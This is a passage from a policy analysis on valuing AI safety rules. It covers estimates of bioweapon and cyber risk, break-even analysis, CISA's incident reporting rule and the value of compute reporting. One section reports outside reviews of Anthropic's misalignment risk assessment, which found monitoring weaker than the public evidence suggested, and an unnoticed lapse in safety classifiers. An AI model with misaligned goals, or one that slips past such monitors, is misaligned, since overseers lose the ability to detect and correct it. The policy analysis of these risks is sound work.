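- what share would try in a given year;
- what share of attacks would grow into an epidemic;
- how many people such an epidemic would kill.

In the main AI scenario, an extra 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering become able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and AI also helps attackers plan. The number of people who could carry out an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, probably because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try than biology PhDs. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

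The uncertainty is much larger than this sevenfold effect. Righetti's 90 percent range for the baseline is 0.02 to 1.4 percent, so the upper end is 70 times the lower. With AI, the range is 0.15 to 13 percent. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower central figures, 0.1 percent without AI and 0.6 percent with it. The ratio between the two scenarios may be more reliable than either probability, because many of the same assumptions go into both.

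An analyst can estimate the share of the risk a rule removes separately from the baseline probability. If DNA screening stopped half of all attackers who would otherwise succeed, it would halve the risk whether the baseline was 0.02 percent or 1.4 percent. The analyst can look for evidence on the screening stage alone, such as how often screeners catch suspicious test orders. But the share would be smaller if attackers could switch to a supplier that doesn't screen.

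Cyberattacks happen often, so a model of cyber risk can start from better data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) begins with attack scenarios, breaks each into steps using a standard catalog of hackers' methods, and estimates the harm without AI. Experts judge how an AI model's score on hacking tests would change each part of the estimate. They use the Delphi method, in which each person answers, sees the others' answers and can revise. LLMs also give estimates, in a parallel process meant to automate the work. Finally, a computer links the estimates and draws from them at random many times to produce a range of results.

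This design lets an analyst update the risk estimate whenever a new AI model is tested. However, linking a test score to actual harm still requires judgment, and the scores that represented the best AI systems in 2025 are already out of date.

### Capabilities that arrived early

Experts have often predicted that dangerous capabilities would arrive later than they did. In the 2025 survey, most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them by April 2025. Four months earlier, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had concluded that the chatbots then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with internet access alone.

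Progress in cyber capabilities has also surprised testers. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers had reviewed the network's security and planted no way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

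AISI switched off the model's safeguards for the test. According to its blog post, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is therefore good evidence of what the model can do, but it doesn't show how often criminals could use the released version to break into a defended company, or how much risk the safeguards remove. Other tests still show limits on what such models can do. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, the closely related GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

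Passing a written biology test is also different from helping someone in a laboratory. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without LLMs and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks related to building a virus. Of those with LLMs, 5.2 percent completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant.

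The Forecasting Research Institute had surveyed 77 forecasters about this trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected a success rate of 27 percent with LLMs and 12 percent without. Forecasters thus underestimated AI on the virology test and overestimated it in the laboratory, so an analyst can't correct their errors by moving every forecast in the same direction.

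The 77 panelists also estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their median was 0.3 percent. When they answered, AI had already matched the top virologists, which a different, earlier panel had predicted would raise the yearly risk to 1.5 percent. The later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the estimate if anything. The comparison suggests that people may revise their estimates less when a capability arrives than they predict in advance. An analyst should therefore ask for a new forecast instead of switching from the old baseline to the old conditional estimate.

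The trial is dated because it used models from mid-2025. More recent evidence is mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored about 44 percent on a test of laboratory protocols, below the expert baseline of 54 percent. But in October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes the statement, which gives no success rates an analyst could put into a model.

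### How far outsiders can confirm a low estimate

Developers also publish their own assessments, mostly in words instead of numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that expected harm from known misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) is "low" and that unknown severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is "very unlikely". A regulator can't multiply these words by a loss. One reader might take "low" to mean 1 in 1,000 a year and another 1 in 100,000, which would change the baseline a hundredfold.

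Three researchers at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

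Their explanation supports a low baseline, but only for the models that Anthropic had in July, and stronger models could raise it. It offers little support for the idea that existing safeguards remove a large share of the risk. The review was also fairly limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither.

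METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risk from AI systems that automate AI research. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help competitors. A regulator who reads these reviews learns that informed outsiders agree the risk is low, but can't check the reasoning or turn "low" into a probability.

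Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to a security commentator's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological misuse. If a safeguard stops 90 percent of attempts when running but is off a quarter of the time, it stops about 68 percent overall, and fewer if attackers discover the gap.

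### Faults of expert elicitation

Experts disagree widely, which a median does not show. In the survey of 77 forecasters, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The table compares the estimates of biological risk as yearly percentages.

| Source | Central estimate | Range | Estimate with stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 0.3 | Not shown | 1.5 |
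| Parry and colleagues | 0.3 | 0.005 to 1 (middle half of answers) | 0.7 |
| Righetti | 0.15 | 0.02 to 1.4 (90 percent range) | 1.0 |
| Righetti's reviewers | 0.1 | 0.01 to 1 (90 percent range) | 0.6 |

The central estimates look similar, but they only weakly confirm each other, because the forecasters read much of the same literature and Righetti used survey data when choosing the model's inputs. The estimates also cover different events. Righetti's figures include only attacks by individuals and very small groups, while the survey by Parry and colleagues includes laboratory accidents. The AI scenarios range from a test score to a fivefold improvement in novices' laboratory success.

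The wording of a question can greatly change the answer. In a follow-up to a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The median was about 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of other rare events. Experts who work with small probabilities are probably less sensitive to wording, but an agency should still test more than one version of its question.

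Nobody has a track record on disasters that have never happened. If the true risk is 0.3 percent a year, the chance that nothing happens for a decade is about 97 percent. At 0.03 percent a year it is about 99.7 percent, so a decade without a disaster is very weak evidence about which forecast was right. Analysts can check forecasts only on related questions, as Parry and colleagues did with the laboratory trial. Forecasters with strong general records were the most accurate, with median predictions of 8 percent without LLMs and 16 percent with them. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 percent. The groups were small, so these differences may be partly due to chance.

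Forecasters' accuracy on the trial was only weakly related to their estimates of the larger risk of an outbreak. The most accurate fifth gave a median estimate of 0.18 percent, not far below the 0.3 percent for all forecasters. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. Their answers also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some of the agreement may be conformity.

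### Presenting the range

Circular A-4 calls for a formal analysis of uncertainty when a rule's effects reach $1 billion a year, and it allows agencies to fill gaps in the data with expert judgment. Reporting only the average judgment can hide most of what the experts think. If five experts put a yearly risk at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 percent, the median is 0.1 percent and the mean is 2.2 percent.

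The mean is the right figure if each expert is equally likely to be correct, because expected loss rises in proportion to probability. But one expert's answer accounts for 90 percent of the mean, and without it the mean falls to about 0.3 percent. The median doesn't depend on any single extreme answer, but it gives almost no weight to the possibility that the most worried expert is right. An agency should show all five answers and explain its choice of average for the main estimate.

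It should also keep the baseline probability separate from the share of it that the rule removes, because readers may accept one and doubt the other. The table shows the cut in yearly probability, in chances per million, for a range of illustrative values. For the reference catastrophe, each chance per million removed is worth $100,000 a year.

| Baseline probability | 1% removed | 10% removed | 50% removed |
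|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.1% a year | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| 1% a year | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The middle cell is a cut in probability of 100 in a million, worth $10 million a year, while the full table runs from $100,000 to $500 million. An agency that printed only the middle figure would overstate the precision of its estimate. It can narrow the table if it has evidence for one of the two numbers, such as a trial showing that a safeguard blocks about half of attempts. If it has evidence for neither, it should say that the whole table is plausible.

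## Break-even analysis when the probability is unknown

When the evidence supports neither a baseline probability nor the share of it that a rule removes, an analyst can work backwards from the cost. The break-even probability is the cut in the yearly chance of a disaster at which a rule's benefits just equal its costs:

break-even probability = yearly cost ÷ loss from one event

For a rule that costs $50 million a year and addresses the reference catastrophe, that is

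$50 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.0005

or 0.05 percentage points a year. Officials then judge whether the rule could plausibly lower the yearly chance by that much, which would mean preventing one such catastrophe every 2,000 years on average.

To calculate the yearly cost, analysts spread any upfront spending over the life of the rule, so $500 million spent at the start of a 20-year rule becomes about $34 million a year at a 3 percent discount rate and $47 million at 7 percent. They then subtract the benefits they can measure. If the $50 million rule has co-benefits of $20 million a year, the reduction in catastrophe risk only has to justify the remaining $30 million, and the threshold falls to 0.03 percentage points. Analysts add the cost of any countervailing risks, which raises the threshold.

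Whether 0.05 percentage points is a lot depends on the baseline:

| Baseline yearly chance | Share of the risk the rule must remove |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.05% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 500%, which is impossible |

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 recommends a break-even or "threshold" analysis when benefits that cannot be quantified are important to the decision. OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), a revision that was briefly in force, said only that agencies "may also consider" one. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (2024), quotes a passage from the circular that fits rare disasters closely: if an agency can estimate the damage from a catastrophe but not the change in its probability, it can show how large a reduction in probability would make the rule worthwhile or change which alternative is best.

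### Homeland security rules

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to justify rules meant to protect against terrorism. Its analysts could estimate the cost of a security measure and the damage from an attack, but past attacks were a poor guide to the chance of the next one because terrorists choose when and where to strike. CISA, which is part of DHS, notes that the department has therefore used break-even analysis to compare the cost of a rule with the losses from a terrorist attack or another extremely rare event.

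One such rule was the Western Hemisphere Travel Initiative, which required travelers entering by land from Canada or Mexico to show a passport or another approved document. Willis and LaTourrette, two researchers at RAND, worked through its numbers in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2008). They took the expected yearly loss from terrorism in the United States from a commercial risk model, so they could calculate the break-even point as a share of the risk:

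break-even share = yearly cost ÷ expected yearly loss

| Expected yearly loss from terrorism | Share the rule must remove |
|---|---|
| Half the standard estimate | 14 to 26% |
| Standard estimate, $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion | 7 to 13% |
| Double the standard estimate | 3.5 to 6.6% |

The range within each row comes from different ways of valuing deaths and injuries. The standard estimate implies that the rule cost roughly $350 million a year.

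To break even, the rule would have to cut the expected loss from terrorist attacks of every kind by 7 to 13 percent, but it could stop only attackers who would otherwise have entered by land. The September 11 hijackers had all arrived by air. If land crossings accounted for a tenth of the risk, the rule could remove at most 10 percent of it. It might then break even at the higher loss estimate, but not at the lower one.

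### The cyber incident reporting proposal

The closest precedent for AI reporting is a rule that CISA proposed in April 2024 under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Organizations in sectors such as energy, finance and health care would have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA would analyze the reports and warn others, who could then fix the same weakness before they were attacked. Compute reporting would similarly depend on someone analyzing the reports and others acting on the warnings, but developers would report ordinary training runs before anything had gone wrong.

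CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 organizations and cost $2.6 billion over 11 years. Spread evenly at a 2 percent discount rate, that is $244.6 million a year, with a range of $225.4 million to $415.4 million. The undiscounted costs break down as follows:

| Cost over 11 years | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Reading the rule and keeping up with it | 1,056 |
| Preserving data and records | 306 |
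| Filling in reports | 79 |
| Help desk calls and enforcement | 4 |
| Government staff and technology | 1,175 |

Filling in the reports accounts for only 3 percent of the total. CISA expected to spend much more on analyzing and sharing them. The cost of reading the rule includes $432 million for nearly 13 million organizations that would read just enough to learn that it doesn't cover them. A reporting rule with a clear threshold and few possible respondents would avoid most of that expense.

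CISA described the benefits only in words. They include earlier detection of large attacks, faster software fixes and better evidence for prosecutors. The agency said it had "considered" a break-even analysis, and it collected most of the data needed for one. Its data came from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm that had studied 1,893 cyber incidents with known losses from 2012 to 2021. But in the analysis published with the proposal, CISA did not divide the cost by the loss, and it asked for comments on whether break-even analysis would be suitable.

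The division is simple, and the result depends heavily on which loss goes into it:

| Loss per incident | What the figure represents | Incidents the rule must prevent each year |
|---|---|---|
| $266,000 | Typical incident (geometric mean) | 920 |
| $25 million | Average incident | 10 |
| $52 million | 95th percentile | 4.7 |
| $82 million | Median business interruption, from another Cyentia report | 3.0 |

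CISA favored an estimate of $52 million per incident because the rule covers only substantial incidents. At that cost, the rule would have to prevent five incidents a year to break even. That is a small share of the roughly 15,800 incident reports CISA expected each year, but those incidents could not plausibly average $52 million each, because the losses would total about $820 billion a year, or nearly 3 percent of US output. Cyentia's data contain only about ten incidents a year that cost $52 million or more, so the rule would have to prevent roughly half of them.

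Total losses are a better test. At an average of $25 million each, 189 incidents a year cause about $4.7 billion in recorded losses, so the rule breaks even if it prevents about 5 percent of them. The true break-even percentage is probably lower, because many victims never disclose their losses.

There is some evidence that the rule could achieve this. CISA cites research by the security company Bitsight, which found that organizations were nearly five times as likely to fix a weakness quickly if CISA had issued an alert about it. But CISA already issues alerts without mandatory reports, so only earlier, better or additional alerts count as benefits of the rule. CISA may also choose the most serious weaknesses for its alerts, and organizations would probably fix many of those quickly without an alert. The rule could plausibly break even, though nobody has shown that it would.

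The proposal is a weaker precedent for catastrophic AI risk. CISA pointed out that cyber incidents are far more common than the terrorist attacks in earlier DHS analyses. Its data can therefore support a break-even threshold in incidents per year. There is no record of AI catastrophes, so an analyst would have to go back to a probability threshold.

CISA missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for a final rule. According to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), the agency took more time because industry objected to the number of companies covered, the overlap with other reporting rules and the large number of minor incidents likely to be reported. At town halls CISA held in June 2026, many participants asked it not to cover organizations based on size alone. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber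 Rule Changes Ahead*, report that CISA committed to no changes but repeatedly asked for specific wording.

The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Such reviews can take up to 90 days. The draft text is not public (Wiley, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*), so it is unclear whether the final analysis includes a break-even calculation. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

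### Sunstein's defense and Farber's critique

CISA borrowed its case for break-even analysis from *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) by Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012. Sunstein argues that an agency that can't quantify a benefit can still offer a conditional justification by stating what would have to be true for the benefits to justify the costs. Readers can then judge whether the assumptions are plausible, and officials can test them as new information arrives. An expert can dispute the claim that a rule cuts a yearly risk by at least 0.05 percentage points much more easily than a bare statement that the benefits justify the costs.

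Daniel Farber, also a law professor, responded in *Breaking Bad?* (2014) that the method is useful in fewer cases than this suggests. An agency uses break-even analysis because it doesn't know how large a benefit is, but it needs some idea of the benefit's size to tell whether it exceeds the threshold.

Righetti's 90 percent range for the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic, without help from AI, runs from 0.02 to 1.4 percent. If the reference catastrophe had the same range, the $50 million rule would have to remove between 3.6 percent and 250 percent of the risk to break even. An official who approved the rule on that basis would still be guessing whether its benefits exceed its costs.

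Farber's objection has less force when a rule is very cheap or very expensive. A rule costing $1 million a year would break even by removing 5 percent of the risk at the bottom of the range, and a smaller share at any higher risk. A rule costing $5 billion a year would need to cut the risk by 5 percentage points, which is more than the entire risk even at the top of the range. An agency can therefore reach a fairly firm conclusion about both rules without settling on a probability. Sunstein relies on the same idea, because upper and lower bounds are often easier to defend than a single estimate. For the $50 million rule, though, the bounds are too far apart to support a conclusion.

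Sunstein's hope that agencies will test their assumptions later is also more realistic for some rules than others. CISA could check after a few years whether its alerts had become faster and whether organizations had acted on them. But waiting to see whether a catastrophe happened would not show whether a rule had cut its probability by the claimed 0.05 percentage points.

### Four common errors and their remedies

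**Choosing a disaster large enough to justify anything.** The threshold falls as the assumed loss rises, so an agency can make almost any rule look reasonable. These are the thresholds for a rule costing $50 million a year, at $10 million per death:

| Deaths in the disaster | Loss | Break-even cut in yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 billion | 1 in 20 |
| 10,000 | $100 billion | 1 in 2,000 |
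| 1 million | $10 trillion | 1 in 200,000 |
| All 340 million Americans | $3.4 quadrillion | 1 in 68 million |

The usual sign of this error is a single, very large scenario with a threshold so small that no evidence could contradict it. Analysts can avoid it by showing several sizes of disaster and estimating a baseline probability for each, since larger disasters are usually less likely. If a disaster with a million deaths is 1,000 times less likely than the reference catastrophe, its expected loss is a tenth as large, so the rule would have to remove ten times as large a share of the risk to break even.

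Agencies often respond to one disaster with several rules. If each rule is credited with preventing the same event, each can pass a break-even test that the rules would fail if tested together. In 2021 a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the East Coast, for about a week. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three DHS rules that followed, from CISA, the Coast Guard and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). Some pipeline operators at ports could fall under all three.

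TSA's proposal would cost about $214 million a year on average, compared with $244.6 million for CISA's. Suppose both agencies justified their rules by a cyberattack that would be as costly as the reference catastrophe and has a 0.4 percent chance of happening each year. To break even, TSA's rule would need to remove 54 percent of that risk and CISA's 61 percent. Either reduction might be possible alone, but the two rules could not both break even this way, because together they would have to remove 115 percent of the risk.

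Analyses from different agencies may contain this error if they cite the same past disaster. The agencies can avoid it by adding up the costs of their proposals and comparing the combined threshold with a single baseline. That baseline should include the effects of any rule already in force, such as the Coast Guard's.

A break-even analysis that tests only one version of a rule can miss a provision that costs more than it is worth, because the rule as a whole may still break even. An analysis has this weakness if it gives a break-even threshold for the preferred option but only costs for the alternatives. CISA estimated the costs of three cheaper versions of its rule but not their benefits, and rejected them because it thought the savings were too small to justify the lost benefits.

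A separate threshold for each provision would have made that judgment easier to check. Keeping records for two years instead of six months adds $18 million a year to the cost. At $52 million per incident, the longer period has to prevent one more incident about every three years to break even. Industry again opposed covering organizations because of their size at the town halls. That provision adds up to $26.6 million a year, and at that cost it has to prevent one more incident about every two years. CISA thought dropping it would save less than that, because the agency would need new criteria to cover some of the same organizations. The thresholds show how many incidents the agency has to believe each provision would prevent to justify its cost, though not which version is best.

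An analysis may mistakenly report the cut in risk that a rule needs to break even without estimating how large a cut the rule could achieve. Such analyses often omit the baseline risk, which is the easiest sign of the mistake to spot. Analysts can correct this by calculating the largest possible cut from favorable but realistic assumptions about coverage, compliance and the safeguard's effectiveness. For example, if the rule could remove at most 36 percent of a baseline risk of 0.1 percent a year, the largest possible cut is 0.036 percentage points a year.

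For the reference catastrophe, that cut is worth $36 million a year, so a rule costing $50 million a year would need at least $14 million a year in other benefits to break even.

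## Valuing a rule that only collects information

A safety standard can directly lower the chance of a disaster by making companies change what they build or how they run it, but a rule that only requires reports prevents nothing by itself. The benefit of a reporting rule is the value of information, which is the expected gain from making better-informed decisions. Masinter (2020) explains in *The Value of Information* that estimating this value amounts to a cost-benefit analysis of gathering more information, which can improve a decision but costs something to obtain.

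### A decision with two actions

The basic formula compares the same decision with and without the information:

value of information = expected net benefit of deciding with it − expected net benefit of deciding without it

Suppose developers carry out 50 large training runs a year, and each has a 0.02 percent chance of leading to the reference catastrophe, or about 1 percent a year in total. For each run, the government can intervene or leave it alone. Intervening costs $200 million, mostly through delay, and prevents the catastrophe half the time. If officials can't tell the runs apart, the expected net benefit of intervening in any one of them is

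(0.0002 × 0.5 × $100 billion) − $200 million = −$190 million

so they leave every run alone, for a net benefit of zero. If reports showed for certain which runs were dangerous, officials would intervene only in those. The expected net benefit per run would be

0.0002 × (0.5 × $100 billion − $200 million) = $9.96 million

or $498 million a year for all 50. That is the value of perfect information, and it sets a ceiling on what real reports could be worth.

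Information has value only if it might change the decision. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a clean-air policy that officials will adopt only if it prevents more than 500 strokes a year. The best estimate is 375, so they would reject it on current evidence, but the true number could plausibly be from about 120 to 800. If research showed that it was 700, officials would adopt the policy and prevent 200 more strokes a year than they needed to justify the cost. If it was 300, they would still reject the policy, and the research would have had no value for this decision.

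### From a report to a prevented disaster

For a safety report to prevent the reference catastrophe, three things have to happen:

1. A danger exists that would lead to the catastrophe and that the government would otherwise miss (a 1 percent chance each year).
2. A report reveals the danger and the government acts in time (10 percent of such cases).
3. The action works (50 percent of the time).

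The cut in yearly risk is

0.01 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.0005

or 0.05 percentage points, which is worth $50 million a year. This is about a tenth of the value of perfect information, because reports lead to timely action in only a tenth of cases.

The 10 percent may look pessimistic, but several fairly likely steps can multiply to a small number. If the rule covers 80 percent of the danger, half of the relevant reports contain a warning sign, analysts recognize half of those signs, and officials act in time on half of what the analysts find, the result is

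0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10 percent

Reports can also lead officials to stop something harmless. If a mistaken intervention costs $200 million and has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, the expected cost is $10 million a year, which leaves a benefit of $40 million. Justified interventions cost money too, but they happen so rarely in this example that their expected cost is only $200,000 a year.

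These figures imply about 50 mistaken interventions for every justified one. The rule can still be worthwhile, because the catastrophe would cost 500 times as much as a mistaken intervention. But after several false alarms, officials may be less willing to act on the next warning. Something similar may happen in air traffic control. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026), who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), cites research estimating that 81 to 87 percent of the collision alerts controllers receive are nuisance alerts. She warns that so many may dull controllers' responses to the critical ones.

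The table changes one assumption at a time. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year and leave out the cost of writing and reading the reports.

| Assumption changed | Benefit before false alarms | Benefit after false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40 |
| Yearly chance of a missed danger is 0.1% | 5 | −5 |
| Reports lead to timely action in 1% of cases | 5 | −5 |
| Reports lead to timely action in 30% of cases | 150 | 140 |
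| The action works 10% of the time | 10 | 0 |
| The action always works | 100 | 90 |
| Yearly chance of a mistaken intervention is 25% | 50 | 0 |
| A mistaken intervention costs $2 billion | 50 | −50 |

Halving any of the three probabilities in the chain halves the $50 million, but a government can influence some of them more than others. The chance of a missed danger is probably the most uncertain, and a reporting rule does not change it. If that chance is below 0.2 percent a year, false alarms outweigh the benefit. More effective action could at most double the benefit. The probability of timely action has the most room to improve, since it starts at only 10 percent. An agency may therefore gain more from hiring analysts and planning its response than from asking for longer reports.

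Officials could catch more dangers by acting on weaker evidence, but they would also make more mistakes. If this raised timely action from 10 to 15 percent of cases and the chance of a mistaken intervention from 5 to 20 percent, the benefit would fall from $40 million to $35 million. Asking questions before intervening may be better. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for compute reporting would have given companies 30 days to answer the government's questions and seven days to clarify their answers (Bullock, 2024, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*). If such questions ruled out four fifths of the mistaken interventions, but the delay let a tenth of the preventable disasters happen, the benefit would be $43 million.

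### When information is worth nothing

Even accurate reports have no value if the government can't act on them. The Commerce proposal relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that authorizes the government to gather information. If officials had discovered a dangerous training run, they would probably have needed another legal authority or the developer's cooperation to stop it. An impact analysis should therefore identify the decisions that the reports could change and who has the power to make them.

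Reports can also arrive too late. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, compared two hypothetical tests of a chemical that might be deadly. One test took a year and cost $5,000, while the other took five years, cost $5 million and was much more precise. In one scenario, the quick test saved society about $7 billion compared with deciding immediately. The slow test left society about $2.3 billion worse off, because people remained exposed while regulators waited for the results. In another scenario, a test that removed 70 percent of the uncertainty in five years was worth about as much as one that removed 40 percent almost at once.

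For AI, much of a reporting rule's value depends on whether reports arrive before training ends. The Commerce proposal required quarterly reports on training runs planned for the next six months. The AI developer Anthropic asked in its comments for reports twice a year instead. That would have saved some paperwork, but a developer could have planned a three-month run just after one report and finished it before the next. With quarterly reports, the government would probably have learned of the run before it ended.

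A report adds nothing if the government already knows what is in it. Bullock notes that AI developers were sharing some safety information voluntarily in 2024, though they chose what to share and when. That information belongs in the baseline, as do any reports that state laws already require. If officials would learn of half the dangers without the rule, the chance of a danger they would otherwise miss is halved, and so is the rule's benefit. Reports are likely to add more when they cover things outsiders can't observe. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers disclose the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of models they use only inside the company.

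The benefit also depends on the reporting threshold, which determines which developers have to report. If the threshold covered 20 percent of the danger instead of 80 percent, the $50 million benefit would fall to $12.5 million. It would fall to zero if all the danger came from models trained with less computing power than the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) has a section on how governments should set such thresholds.

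### Collecting data before deciding on stricter rules

Early data from reports may also help a government decide whether it needs a stricter rule. This benefit is a form of option value, the value of keeping a choice open, which the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* traces to a 1974 paper by Arrow and Fisher.

Suppose a strict safety rule would cost $200 million a year and halve the risk of the reference catastrophe. Officials think there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is 1 percent a year and a 90 percent chance that it is only 0.01 percent. The rule would be worth $500 million a year in the first case and $5 million in the second, so its expected benefit is

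(0.1 × $500 million) + (0.9 × $5 million) = $54.5 million

which is well below its cost. On current evidence, officials should not adopt it. But if two years of reports would show which risk estimate is right, they could adopt the rule only if the risk is high, for an expected gain of

0.1 × ($500 million − $200 million) = $30 million a year

Over the following eight years, that gain has a present value of about $199 million at a 3 percent discount rate and $156 million at 7 percent. Real reports would probably leave some doubt about the risk, so the data would be worth less.

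Collecting data is not always a reason to wait. If officials thought the two risk levels were equally likely, the strict rule would have an expected benefit of $252.5 million a year and would be worth its cost. Waiting two years would give up $52.5 million a year in expected net benefits. Unless companies had to make large investments they couldn't recover, it would be better to adopt the rule immediately, keep collecting data, and repeal the rule if the risk turned out to be low.

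Officials could also get better at interpreting the reports as they work with them. Bullock argues that working out what to collect and what it means takes experience, which the Commerce Department would have gained under its proposal. In the earlier example, if analysts learned to recognize three quarters of the warning signs instead of half, the share of cases with timely action would rise from 10 to 15 percent, adding $25 million a year to the benefit.

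Agencies don't often include option value in their analyses. The 2023 draft of Circular A-4 suggested considering it for some rules, such as those on exhaustible resources or endangered species. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* argued for much wider use. That seems right for new technologies, where a few years of data could change the best decision. But an agency that claims option value should say which later decision the data would inform, because otherwise almost any data collection could seem worthwhile.

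### Greenhouse gas reporting

Reporting duties can also change how the companies that report behave. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023) cites disclosure rules for restaurant hygiene and mine safety as examples. Researchers have studied this effect closely for greenhouse gases. Since 2010, US facilities that emit more than 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year have had to report their emissions to EPA, which publishes the data.

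*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (CSR stands for corporate social responsibility) compares power plants that had to report with plants that did not. The reporting plants reduced their emission rates by 7 percent relative to the others. But there was no such reduction across whole companies, apparently because some owners shifted emissions to plants that did not have to report. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues similarly found that, compared with other companies, those covered by the reporting program improved their carbon intensity but did not reduce their total emissions.

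Tomar (2019), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that facilities' emissions fell 7.9 percent after the data became public. Facilities seem to have compared themselves with their peers and made cuts partly because their owners worried about future laws. Measuring emissions without publishing them did not seem to reduce them. Confidential reports to a government may therefore do little to change developers' behavior. Even a small effect could be valuable, though. If the reporting requirement led developers to remove 1 percent of a 1 percent yearly risk of the reference catastrophe, that would be worth $10 million a year.

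In September 2025, EPA proposed ending the program and said this would save businesses up to $2.4 billion (EPA, 2025). It argued that the program was "not directly related to a potential regulation" and had no material impact on health or the environment. The argument has some merit, because the data are less valuable for EPA's own decisions if it does not plan to regulate. But EPA leaves out companies' decisions, which the studies suggest did change, even if the effect on total emissions is doubtful. The proposal covers 46 categories of sources and was still pending in February 2026, according to an agency fact sheet (EPA, 2026).

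### Close calls near Reagan National Airport

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Valued at $10 million per death, the loss of life alone comes to $670 million. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had years of data on close encounters there but did not analyze that data sufficiently or act in time, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

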